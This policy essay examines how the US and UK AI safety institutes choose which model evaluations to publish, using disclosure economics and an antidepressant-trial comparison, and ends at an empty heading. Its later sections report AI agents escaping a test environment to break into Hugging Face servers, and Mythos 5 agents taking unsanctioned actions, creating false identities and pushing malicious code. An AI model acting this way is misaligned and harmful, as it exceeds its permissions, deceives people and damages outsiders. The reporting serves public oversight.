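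A broader count would include the 2024 exercise with Singapore on Meta's Llama 3.1 and three products whose developers described American testing: ChatGPT Agent, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. That would bring the total to 11 models with some public account of their tests and leave at least 30 evaluations without one, apart from any brief mentions in system cards.

All these shares are uncertain because NIST has not defined what counts as one evaluation. If it counts several rounds on successive versions of one model separately, the total covers fewer than 40 models and the published share is higher. If it counts every model that staff ran for comparison, the published share could be much higher, since the DeepSeek V4 Pro report alone draws on results from 35 models. However, a point on a chart in a report about another model gives much less information than an account of what testers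 found. Some of the unseen tests also concern models that their developers had not released by May 2026, so no report on those was due yet.

NIST could show how much testing stays unseen by publishing a list with one line for each test, leaving out the names of unreleased models. Its news page is not a substitute, because a listing there whose newest entry is the May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro omits the earlier report on Kimi K2 Thinking.

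### The British total

Beaumont wrote that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025. By then, at least nine had appeared by name in public accounts of its tests: the two in the joint reports, the three Anthropic models in the alignment post, Llama 3.1, and three other products that OpenAI and Anthropic described (GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Opus 4). The institute's research papers may name others.

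The published share of testing is higher in Britain than in the United States by most ways of counting. The pooled charts also include some information from the remaining tests, but customers, journalists and regulators cannot connect any of those results with a product.

Later publications sometimes reveal how much UK AISI knew earlier. Its December 2025 Trends Report estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, and described this as an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026, staff reached a new internal estimate of 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year, compared with just under threefold for the earlier estimate. UK AISI published the new estimate in May, so outsiders had only the slower figure for about three months. It added that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had by then substantially exceeded both trends.

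In July, UK AISI released results from internal tests in 2025 alongside new results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together, they showed that the best models with public weights were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The Kimi K3 assessment contains another sign of unpublished testing. At the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete "The Last Ones", one of UK AISI's simulated attacks. UK AISI and CAISI wrote that by 23 July four publicly available closed models had completed it, with the best two succeeding in six and seven of ten attempts. The assessment does not name any of the four.

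## What can an outsider infer when only some results are published?

Most of the two institutes' tests have no public report, so a hospital or journalist who looks up a particular model will usually find nothing. Whether that should worry them depends on how the institutes and developers choose what to publish. Economists have studied a similar problem for more than 40 years, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

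### When silence gives the answer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can keep quiet or be vague, but cannot lie, because buyers can check the claim later at no cost. Suppose the label reads "at least six". If the box held seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and writes the true number.

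Economists call this process unravelling, and it would work the same way for AI tests. Suppose five models scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 for resistance to attack, and everyone knows that each model has a score. If no developer published, customers would assume that each model had scored the average, 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 would gain by publishing. The remaining scores average 30, so the developer with 50 would publish next. That would leave an average of 20, so the developer with 30 would publish too. Only the developer with 10 would gain nothing by publishing, and customers could work out that its score was the lowest.

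Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always show everything, so he will never choose a report that gives the buyer a lower estimate of the product's quality than the full data would. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average across all the products the salesman might be selling, so they can never be too high either. The buyer reaches the right estimate through what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only unfavourable data.

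Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to examine only some of the data. The salesman then shows the best items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A reader of a long system card could reason the same way, but only if they knew how many tests there had been.

Milgrom pointed out that his main result similarly requires the buyer to be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside the institutes and developers can verify such a statement about tests of frontier models.

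### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) describe his reasoning in *Random Disclosure Costs*, a manager who has no information cannot prove it, so one with bad news can pretend to have none.

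Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, worked out how much bad news stays hidden. Their equation can be applied to a simple hypothetical. Suppose that test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that there is a probability *q* that nobody tested a given model. Readers who see no score assume some value τ, and a developer publishes only if its score is at least that high. If publishing costs nothing, τ must satisfy

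q(50 − τ) = (1 − q) × τ² / 200

Readers assume a score of τ for any model without a published result. Untested models, which would average 50, raise that assumption, while tested models with hidden low scores lower it, and the two effects balance at τ. If everyone knows that every model has been tested, the untested share *q* is 0, τ is 0 and developers publish every score. If one model in ten is untested, τ is about 24. If half are untested, τ is about 41, so a developer whose model scored 15 withholds the result and readers assume 41. Developers of untested models are at a disadvantage, because readers also assume 41 for their models, which would have averaged 50.

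Government testing creates this uncertainty because neither institute publishes a full list of the models it has tested. A developer with a bad result can let readers assume there was no test. The uncertainty is smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both institutes have tested their models repeatedly, so silence about one of their major models is a stronger warning than silence about a model from a company with no known agreement. But the access agreements are mostly secret, and if one stops a developer from publishing a good result, the developer's silence is no evidence about the score.

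The same problem arises within a single report. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews earlier models and finds that unravelling fails in all of them when the amount of evidence is uncertain and its holder cannot prove there is no more. The UK institute's post on Mythos Preview covered only hacking, and readers could not tell whether staff also had results on biology.

Hidden results sometimes come out later. Jung and Kwon suggest that outsiders can recognise a manager who has been withholding information if investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then shows that the situation is less bad than they feared. Similarly, if independent researchers found a serious flaw in a released model, a developer with a milder test result would have a new reason to publish it, and publication would reveal that the test had taken place.

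Publishing can also do harm, for example by exposing a weakness to attackers. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that this harm varies from case to case in ways outsiders cannot observe, and allow it to depend on what the evidence shows. This fits AI testing, where a finding that a model gives real help with a biological weapon is both bad news for the developer and dangerous to publish in detail. An institute that withheld results only for genuine security reasons would therefore still withhold many of the worst ones, and its failure to publish would still be a warning sign.

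These varying costs also mean that some bad news gets published. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that managers had released many disappointing ones. An institute that publishes one unwelcome finding, as the UK institute did about GPT-6 Astra, may therefore still be withholding others.

### What people conclude from silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or kept quiet. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

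These are ideal conditions for unravelling, because the receiver knows that the sender has a number and showing it is free. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should show it, and receivers should treat silence as a 1. In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if senders always hid a 1 or a 2 and showed everything else, the best guess after silence would be 1.5, but a receiver who thought silence meant nothing would guess 3.

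On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would guess, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. This suggests that a more sceptical public would get more disclosure.

The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. The public also gets little feedback on AI tests, since it seldom learns later what a missing report would have contained. A company that regularly buys AI systems may be more suspicious than a player in a laboratory game, but its task is harder because it often does not know whether a test took place.

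### A worked hypothetical

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the effect, since nobody outside the institutes knows the real ones. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models and find a serious problem in 30% of them. They publish half of the clean results and a tenth of the bad ones, and every report is honest.

| Hypothetical outcome | Models with a serious problem | Models without one | Share with a problem |
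|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | 30 | 350 | 8% |
| No report | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| All tested models | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The reports would make the industry look much better than it is, because only 8% of them describe a serious problem, while 30% of the models have one. A customer whose model has no report should estimate a 44% chance that it has a serious problem.

In general, if a share *p* of models has a problem, and testers publish a share *b* of bad results and a share *g* of clean ones, the chance of a problem given silence is

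p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or 44%.

Now suppose that testers examine only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to whether they have a problem, and that outsiders cannot tell which. Of the 500 tested models, 310 have no report, and 135 of those have a problem. The 500 untested models have no report either, and 150 of them have a problem. In total, 285 of the 810 models without a report, or 35%, have a problem. Because customers do not know which models were tested, a missing report raises their estimate by only five percentage points, from 30% to 35%, compared with 14 when they know that testers examined every model.

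The hypothetical may also be wrong to assume that bad results are less likely to be published. If testers examined every model and published half of the bad results and a tenth of the clean ones, the chance that a model with no published result has a problem would fall to 19%. It is unclear from the published record whether testers are actually more likely to publish good or bad results. The American reports since 2025 mostly cover Chinese models and include many unfavourable findings, while the institutes' largest sets of unpublished results seem to concern American models.

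### The antidepressant trials

In one case from medicine, outsiders could compare the published results with the full set. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, examined trials of 12 antidepressants that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved between 1987 and 2004. Companies had to register with the FDA every trial they meant to use in an application, state their methods in advance and report the results by those methods. The FDA's files therefore included trials that never reached a journal. The researchers used FDA reviews that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act for the eight older drugs, and reviews from the FDA's website for the other four.

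The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were unpublished, 11 appeared in journals as if they were positive, and three appeared as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all 74 trials positive.

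The articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. The researchers measured the benefit as the gap in average scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the typical spread in patients' scores. This averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published figure was about a third too high. The journals overstated the benefit of all 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

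Missing trials caused only part of this increase. By the FDA's analysis, the published trials averaged 0.37, so leaving out the unpublished ones accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.37. The rest came from how the articles presented the trials. In 11 trials that were published as positive, the main measure the company had chosen in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better result.

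Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so some trials they counted as unpublished may have appeared in print. The drugs worked better than a placebo, though by less than it appeared from the journals.

Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 were not positive, so a doctor who knew that a trial existed but could not find it in a journal would have had good reason to suspect a poor result. Most doctors, however, had no list of trials to check. Reporting has since improved but is still incomplete. In an update, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants but only seven of the 15 negative ones.

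The FDA's files gave researchers an independent record to check against because the FDA did not decide which trials the journals would publish. The AI institutes, by contrast, hold all their own results and also help decide which ones the public sees.

### What a fixed rule would change

An institute could remove the distortion by using a publication rule that does not depend on the result, such as publishing a report on every test or on a random sample of tests. The table applies several policies to the hypothetical 1,000 models and shows the chance that a model with no report has a serious problem.

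| Publication policy | All models tested | Half tested, outsiders cannot tell which |
|---|---|---|
| Half of clean results, a tenth of bad ones | 44% | 35% |
| A tenth of clean results, half of bad ones | 19% | 25% |
| Every bad result, no clean ones | 0% | 18% |
| A random fifth of all results | 30% | 30% |
| Every result | Every model has a report | 30% |

Under the random rule, about 30% of the published results would be bad, the same share as among all the models. Customers could infer nothing about a model from the lack of a report. Publishing only the bad results would make the lack of a report reassuring, and would work well if everyone knew which models testers had examined.

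If the institute publishes a random sample of its reports, it should draw the sample after staff have finished writing them. Staff who knew in advance which reports would become public might write those more gently. The institute would also need a numbered list of all its tests and a source of random numbers that it does not control, such as a public lottery. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until it liked the result.

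Even a random sample can mislead by chance if it is small. If 30% of models have a problem and the institute publishes reports on eight models chosen at random, there is about a 6% chance that none of the eight reports describes a problem. A random sample also gives customers of the other models no information about the product they use.

Publishing a report on every test would still leave some things hidden. Readers would learn only about the problems that testers had found, and a short test can miss a serious one. A report could also leave out a dangerous subject or, as the antidepressant articles did, emphasise a favourable measure. The rule would therefore have to cover what goes into each report, and setting the main measures before the test would help with that.

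The rule also could not cover models that the institute never tested. If developers responded by submitting only the models they expected to do well, the untested models would be worse than average, and the lack of a published result would again be a bad sign.

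## Why did the US government stop publishing test reports in 2026, and what replaced them?

In June 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, Trump administration officials told the US institute to pause its public reports, amid growing concern that advanced models could help people mount cyber-attacks or build biological weapons. No law or published agreement required the institute to report on the American models it tested, so an instruction was enough to stop the reports. The administration then set up a review process run mainly by intelligence and cyber-defence agencies, and has refused to publish the rules.

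### Before the order

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such a model could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to those concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, although she did not usually work on AI policy. Two advisers who had shaped that policy, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had left or were about to leave. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was holding his own technical meetings and had clashed with Bessent.

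The US institute was growing at the time. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which its director, Chris Fall, said would help it expand its "work in the public interest", Axios reported. Fall had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who reportedly lost the job after four days.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early access to new models.

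The benchmarking process measures how well a model can hack. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building will count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The 30 days therefore end when the first partners receive the model, which may be well before its public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

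Participation is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing them.

The order lets officials share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it contains no provision for telling the public. It gives NIST a consulting role and does not mention the US institute or forbid it to publish. The benchmarking covers only hacking, so it excludes the biology, software and safeguard tests in the 2024 joint reports.

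The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It also noted that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

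### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials including Cairncross had directed the institute to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new order. Staff would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. A week earlier, OpenAI had called for a stronger institute.

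The White House did not publish the instruction. Its spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. The evidence for the halt is still good, because a senator wrote to the White House about it and ABC News later reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

A temporary pause made practical sense while several agencies were deciding how to measure hacking ability, because a public assessment from the institute could have contradicted a classified one. But the order's last deadline passed on 1 August, and ABC News was still describing the halt in November.

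### The directive to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it switched the models off for everyone.

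The bureau had never used this power to control access to an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent rules on when to use it.

Anthropic first regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, whose names the government did not release. The bureau lifted all the controls on both models on 30 June.

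OpenAI's next model also reached the public in stages. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

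The export directive did not strictly breach the executive order, because the order limits only what its own section on frontier models authorises, and export controls rest on a separate law. But a developer that had watched Anthropic lose its customers within hours would find it harder to refuse a voluntary request. The US institute published no report on any of the three models, so outsiders could not compare the restrictions with its testers' findings.

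### Senator Budd's letter

In a letter dated 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, for the reports to continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Budd argued that publishing findings helps later researchers and that the institute had become a trusted resource for American developers. He put the most weight on its work on Chinese models. He said that by publishing the security weaknesses of DeepSeek's models, the institute had helped businesses avoid unsafe products and shown how American models compared.

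He also accepted much of the administration's case. He praised the NSA's expertise and named threats that secrecy might reduce, including the theft of American technology and attacks in which a foreign state corrupts a model's training data. He therefore asked only that the NSA and the institute work together, and that the institute's research be published "to the extent possible".

Budd's argument is strongest for the Chinese models he discussed. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so an American report discloses little that a foreign government could not learn by testing them itself. A report on an unreleased American model could disclose much more, and Budd did not explain how officials should decide what was possible then.

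### What the institute has published since June

Since the reported halt, the institute has published at least two evaluations, its July reports on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. No later report on a particular model is known. The AI Action Plan's instruction to report on Chinese models may explain why these two went ahead. Without the text of the instruction to pause, outsiders cannot tell whether the pause never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions.

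The last report on an American model, OpenAI's o1, had appeared in December 2024, about 18 months before the instruction, so the pause mainly removed the prospect of new reports. The institute had just signed agreements with three more American developers.

### A clearinghouse and a framework

On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the software vulnerability clearinghouse that the June order had called for. It collects reports of vulnerabilities from across industry and decides which need fixing first. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the White House did not name the participating companies, publish their terms or identify the law that authorised the programme.

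The framework for early access followed, and an official confirmed that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (3 August 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official told reporters that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

Officials met a larger group of companies at the White House the next day. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies had come to review the current draft and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The administration told them it would not release the framework publicly. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the administration also planned a public event later that month to promote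 the framework.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access. Semafor's sources worried that companies outside the meetings would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. The secrecy could therefore weaken the programme, since a voluntary review works only if developers join it.

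The June order makes the government's access to a model subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which the framework was meant to spell out, according to Axios. The framework may also specify who can publish test findings, but the public cannot read any such clause.

More than two months after the White House meeting, the framework's text was still unpublished. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in mid-October, including who had seen the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

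### The case for secrecy

The administration has only outlined its reasons. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. A fuller argument for secrecy is based on what the newest models can do.

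In 2024 the best models failed most expert-level hacking challenges, so publishing their scores gave criminals little help. By spring 2026 Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on an entire company network. A detailed report on such a model would show attackers which defences it could defeat, perhaps before anyone had strengthened them. Early access gives banks, hospitals and power companies a chance to find their own weaknesses first, and publicity during that time could reduce their head start.

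The threshold for a covered model is sensitive for the same reason as test questions. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid review. A foreign intelligence service might learn even more from the tests, since an NSA question set could show which attacks American experts consider difficult and which they already know how to carry out.

Naming the trusted partners could also make them targets for thieves. Each has early access to a powerful model, and some are probably easier to break into than the developer.

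Governments already control other technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's treatment of AI with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement covering exports of items such as sensors and lasers. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers, which is a reason to strictly limit who sees those details. Officials can also publish a withheld report later, but they cannot take back what an enemy has already read.

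This is a good case for withholding the tests, the threshold and, at least during early access, the partners' names, but a weaker one for withholding summary results after release. The UK institute published hacking results for Mythos Preview even while access was still restricted, so a close ally with its own intelligence agencies evidently thought it could disclose such scores safely. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the general procedure for reviewing a model or the law that permits the review.

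### What policy researchers objected to

Some critics objected mainly to the choice of agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that Congress should define each agency's role in law and that the US institute should lead evaluations. Under the executive order, intelligence and cyber defence agencies took the lead, while NIST, which already had an evaluation team, had an advisory role. This matters for publication because intelligence agencies normally work in secret, whereas NIST routinely publishes its measurements and standards.

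Other researchers doubted that the administration could be trusted with so much discretion. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cited cuts to government agencies, conflicting attitudes to regulation and openness to outside interests.

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Center for American Progress article and the Lawfare one, argued that the export controls on Anthropic and the staged release of GPT-5.6 had created a de facto licensing system. Without public criteria, he wrote, a president could give early access to one political party's national committee and refuse it to the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. He did not allege that any of this had happened. Conner acknowledged that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wanted Congress to consider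 a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

His argument does not depend on anyone having abused the system. If officials publish neither the criteria nor the findings, a developer whose model they delay cannot show that they treated a rival differently, and officials who acted fairly cannot prove that they did. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would partly solve both problems without revealing any test questions.

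### The request and the lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on threats to democratic government, requested records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE from ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the participants and their terms, and the legal authority for both programmes, but not for classified benchmarks or thresholds.

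Protect Democracy requested expedited processing, and agencies must decide on such requests within 10 days. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days to respond because it had limited resources to search for and review the records. The nonprofit treated this as a refusal and appealed the next day. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply in time, and the science office asked the nonprofit to submit its request another way.

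Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal court in Washington on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order issued before the full case is decided. It said the matter was urgent because a law protecting companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew it. It also said that new models were coming out every few weeks or months, each perhaps under rules that the public could not see.

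The third reason was an accident in July, when AI models in an internal OpenAI test escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. The same day, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, released their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the AI agents had done. They found that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Protect Democracy argued that outside researchers working on this kind of failure could not know whether the government's review tested for it.

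The comparison shows that a developer and outside evaluators can publish a detailed account of a serious security failure within about six weeks. It is less useful for deciding what to publish about an unreleased model, because in the Hugging Face case the attack had already happened and the victim knew about it.

By 15 September the science office had produced its first records, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026) noted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed little beyond the involvement of Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that of all the ways to manage AI risk, "there's one clearly wrong way: in secrecy".

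On the same day, the nonprofit narrowed its request to four categories in a joint report to the court: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE had given AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records identifying the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

### The letter of 30 October

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. The agencies had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries as follows.

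| Record | Date | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 records, consisting of emails and one Commerce Department letter, naming trusted partners to AI developers | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

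The Information reported that the government refused despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit in September. Narrowing a request determines which records officials must look for, but it does not normally prevent them from claiming exemptions for the records they find.

ONCD cited Exemption 1, which covers national security, and wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Protect Democracy had already pointed out in its complaint that Trump's order calls the benchmarking process classified but does not describe the framework that way. Officials had also discussed the framework with private companies, and the 28 messages went to AI developers. Sending classified information to people without security clearance would normally break the rules.

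None of this proves the claim is false. The remark came from an unnamed official speaking to reporters, so a judge may give it little weight. Some company staff hold clearances. The government can classify a document even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes responsibility and the document has not been officially released. The government would still have to persuade the court that it classified these records properly.

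**Exemption 3, other statutes.** The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also protects companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE. The Act exempts certain information that companies give the government, such as signs of an attack, from disclosure under FOIA. Procedures written by the government and a list of approved partners do not obviously fit that description. The government's claim would be stronger for any passages that repeat what a company reported about a particular threat.

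The government cites Exemption 4, which covers business secrets, because it says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. This is one of its better arguments, since companies usually keep such lists private. The exemption less clearly covers the government's own decision to approve a partner, because that decision did not come from a company.

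Exemption 5 protects internal advice, and it would normally cover the draft executive order because lawyers and officials were still discussing it. Yet the government also identified the draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The final order cites only the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", so the public still does not know which statute, if any, the government relies on.

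The framework is harder to protect as internal advice because an official had called it complete, and in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) the Supreme Court distinguished the discussions that lead to a decision from the rules an agency applies. The government also claimed the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover finished documents. A judge might accept that claim if the framework had served mainly as advice to the president, but the privilege would be less suited to rules meant to guide private companies.

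The government also said it could not reasonably separate any releasable passage from the rest. That is plausible for the 28 messages, which may consist largely of names. It is harder to believe that all seven pages of the framework are equally sensitive, since much of what it was meant to cover is already in the published order.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed in early November. The court could ask the government for more detailed explanations or read the records in private before deciding.

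The index gives outsiders some information about the review, even without the records. The earliest message naming trusted partners is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had finished writing the rules. The latest is dated 17 September, more than two weeks after the lawsuit began. The index does not identify the models or companies involved. It also lists no record described as setting out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, which was one of the four categories of records requested.

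### The September accord and outside auditors

While the lawsuit continued, the administration turned to public commitments by the companies. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

The accord is voluntary, but the administration has since set deadlines for it. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

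Audits of this kind could reveal problems that tests of a finished model miss, such as a company ignoring its own warnings. They would not replace the institute's reports, because an audit of internal controls examines how a company manages risk, while the institute measured what a model could do and how easily attackers could defeat its safeguards.

The December deadlines cover hiring auditors and setting standards, not publishing results. Whether the public sees an auditor's findings will depend on the standards and on each company's agreement with its auditor. Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to publish audit summaries starting in 2028.

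## Does dependence on voluntary access limit what an institute can test or say?

The UK institute has kept publishing since the American halt, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a model without doing so. Later that month, news outlets reported that the White House had asked two developers to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them.

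### The argument from dependence

Fear of losing access can influence an institute even if nobody makes a threat. Staff drafting a report that criticizes a company know that the company will soon decide whether they see its next model. They might choose milder wording, delay the report for a few months, or skip a test that is likely to embarrass the company.

This could happen even if the staff cared only about the public. Let *b* be the public benefit of publishing a blunt report instead of a mild one, *p* the added chance that the developer then withholds its next model, and *L* the value of the tests the institute would lose. The mild report is the better choice whenever

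p × L > b

If the tests an institute would lose are worth 20 times as much to it as blunt wording, a 6% risk of exclusion is enough to justify softening the report. The loss would be large because only a few companies build frontier models. The institute has to estimate the risk, and it may overestimate it after any refusal, whatever the reason. Developers who refuse access give up free expert testing and the credibility that comes with it, which keeps the risk down.

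Outsiders can rarely tell when an institute has softened a report, because a softened report looks the same as a report of a minor problem. One clue is how institutes treat developers whose permission they don't need. The US institute named DeepSeek when its safeguards failed, while the UK institute's Trends Report did not name the systems whose safeguards its experts broke. Dependence on voluntary access could explain this difference, but so could other factors. The US institute had instructions to publish on Chinese models, and naming the weakest system in the UK report would have shown attackers where to start.

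Other British publications are evidence against the argument that dependence on voluntary access limits what an institute can say. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents in the institute's hacking tests took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent created false online identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the tests ended.

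In October its staff published a less favourable study of the same model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The study recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

The institute quickly criticised a named product from a company it relies on. But staying silent would have been risky, because the agents had contacted outsiders and the institute's own set-up had given them internet access. A damaging finding known only to the institute and the developer would be harder to publish.

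### What cooperation can offer

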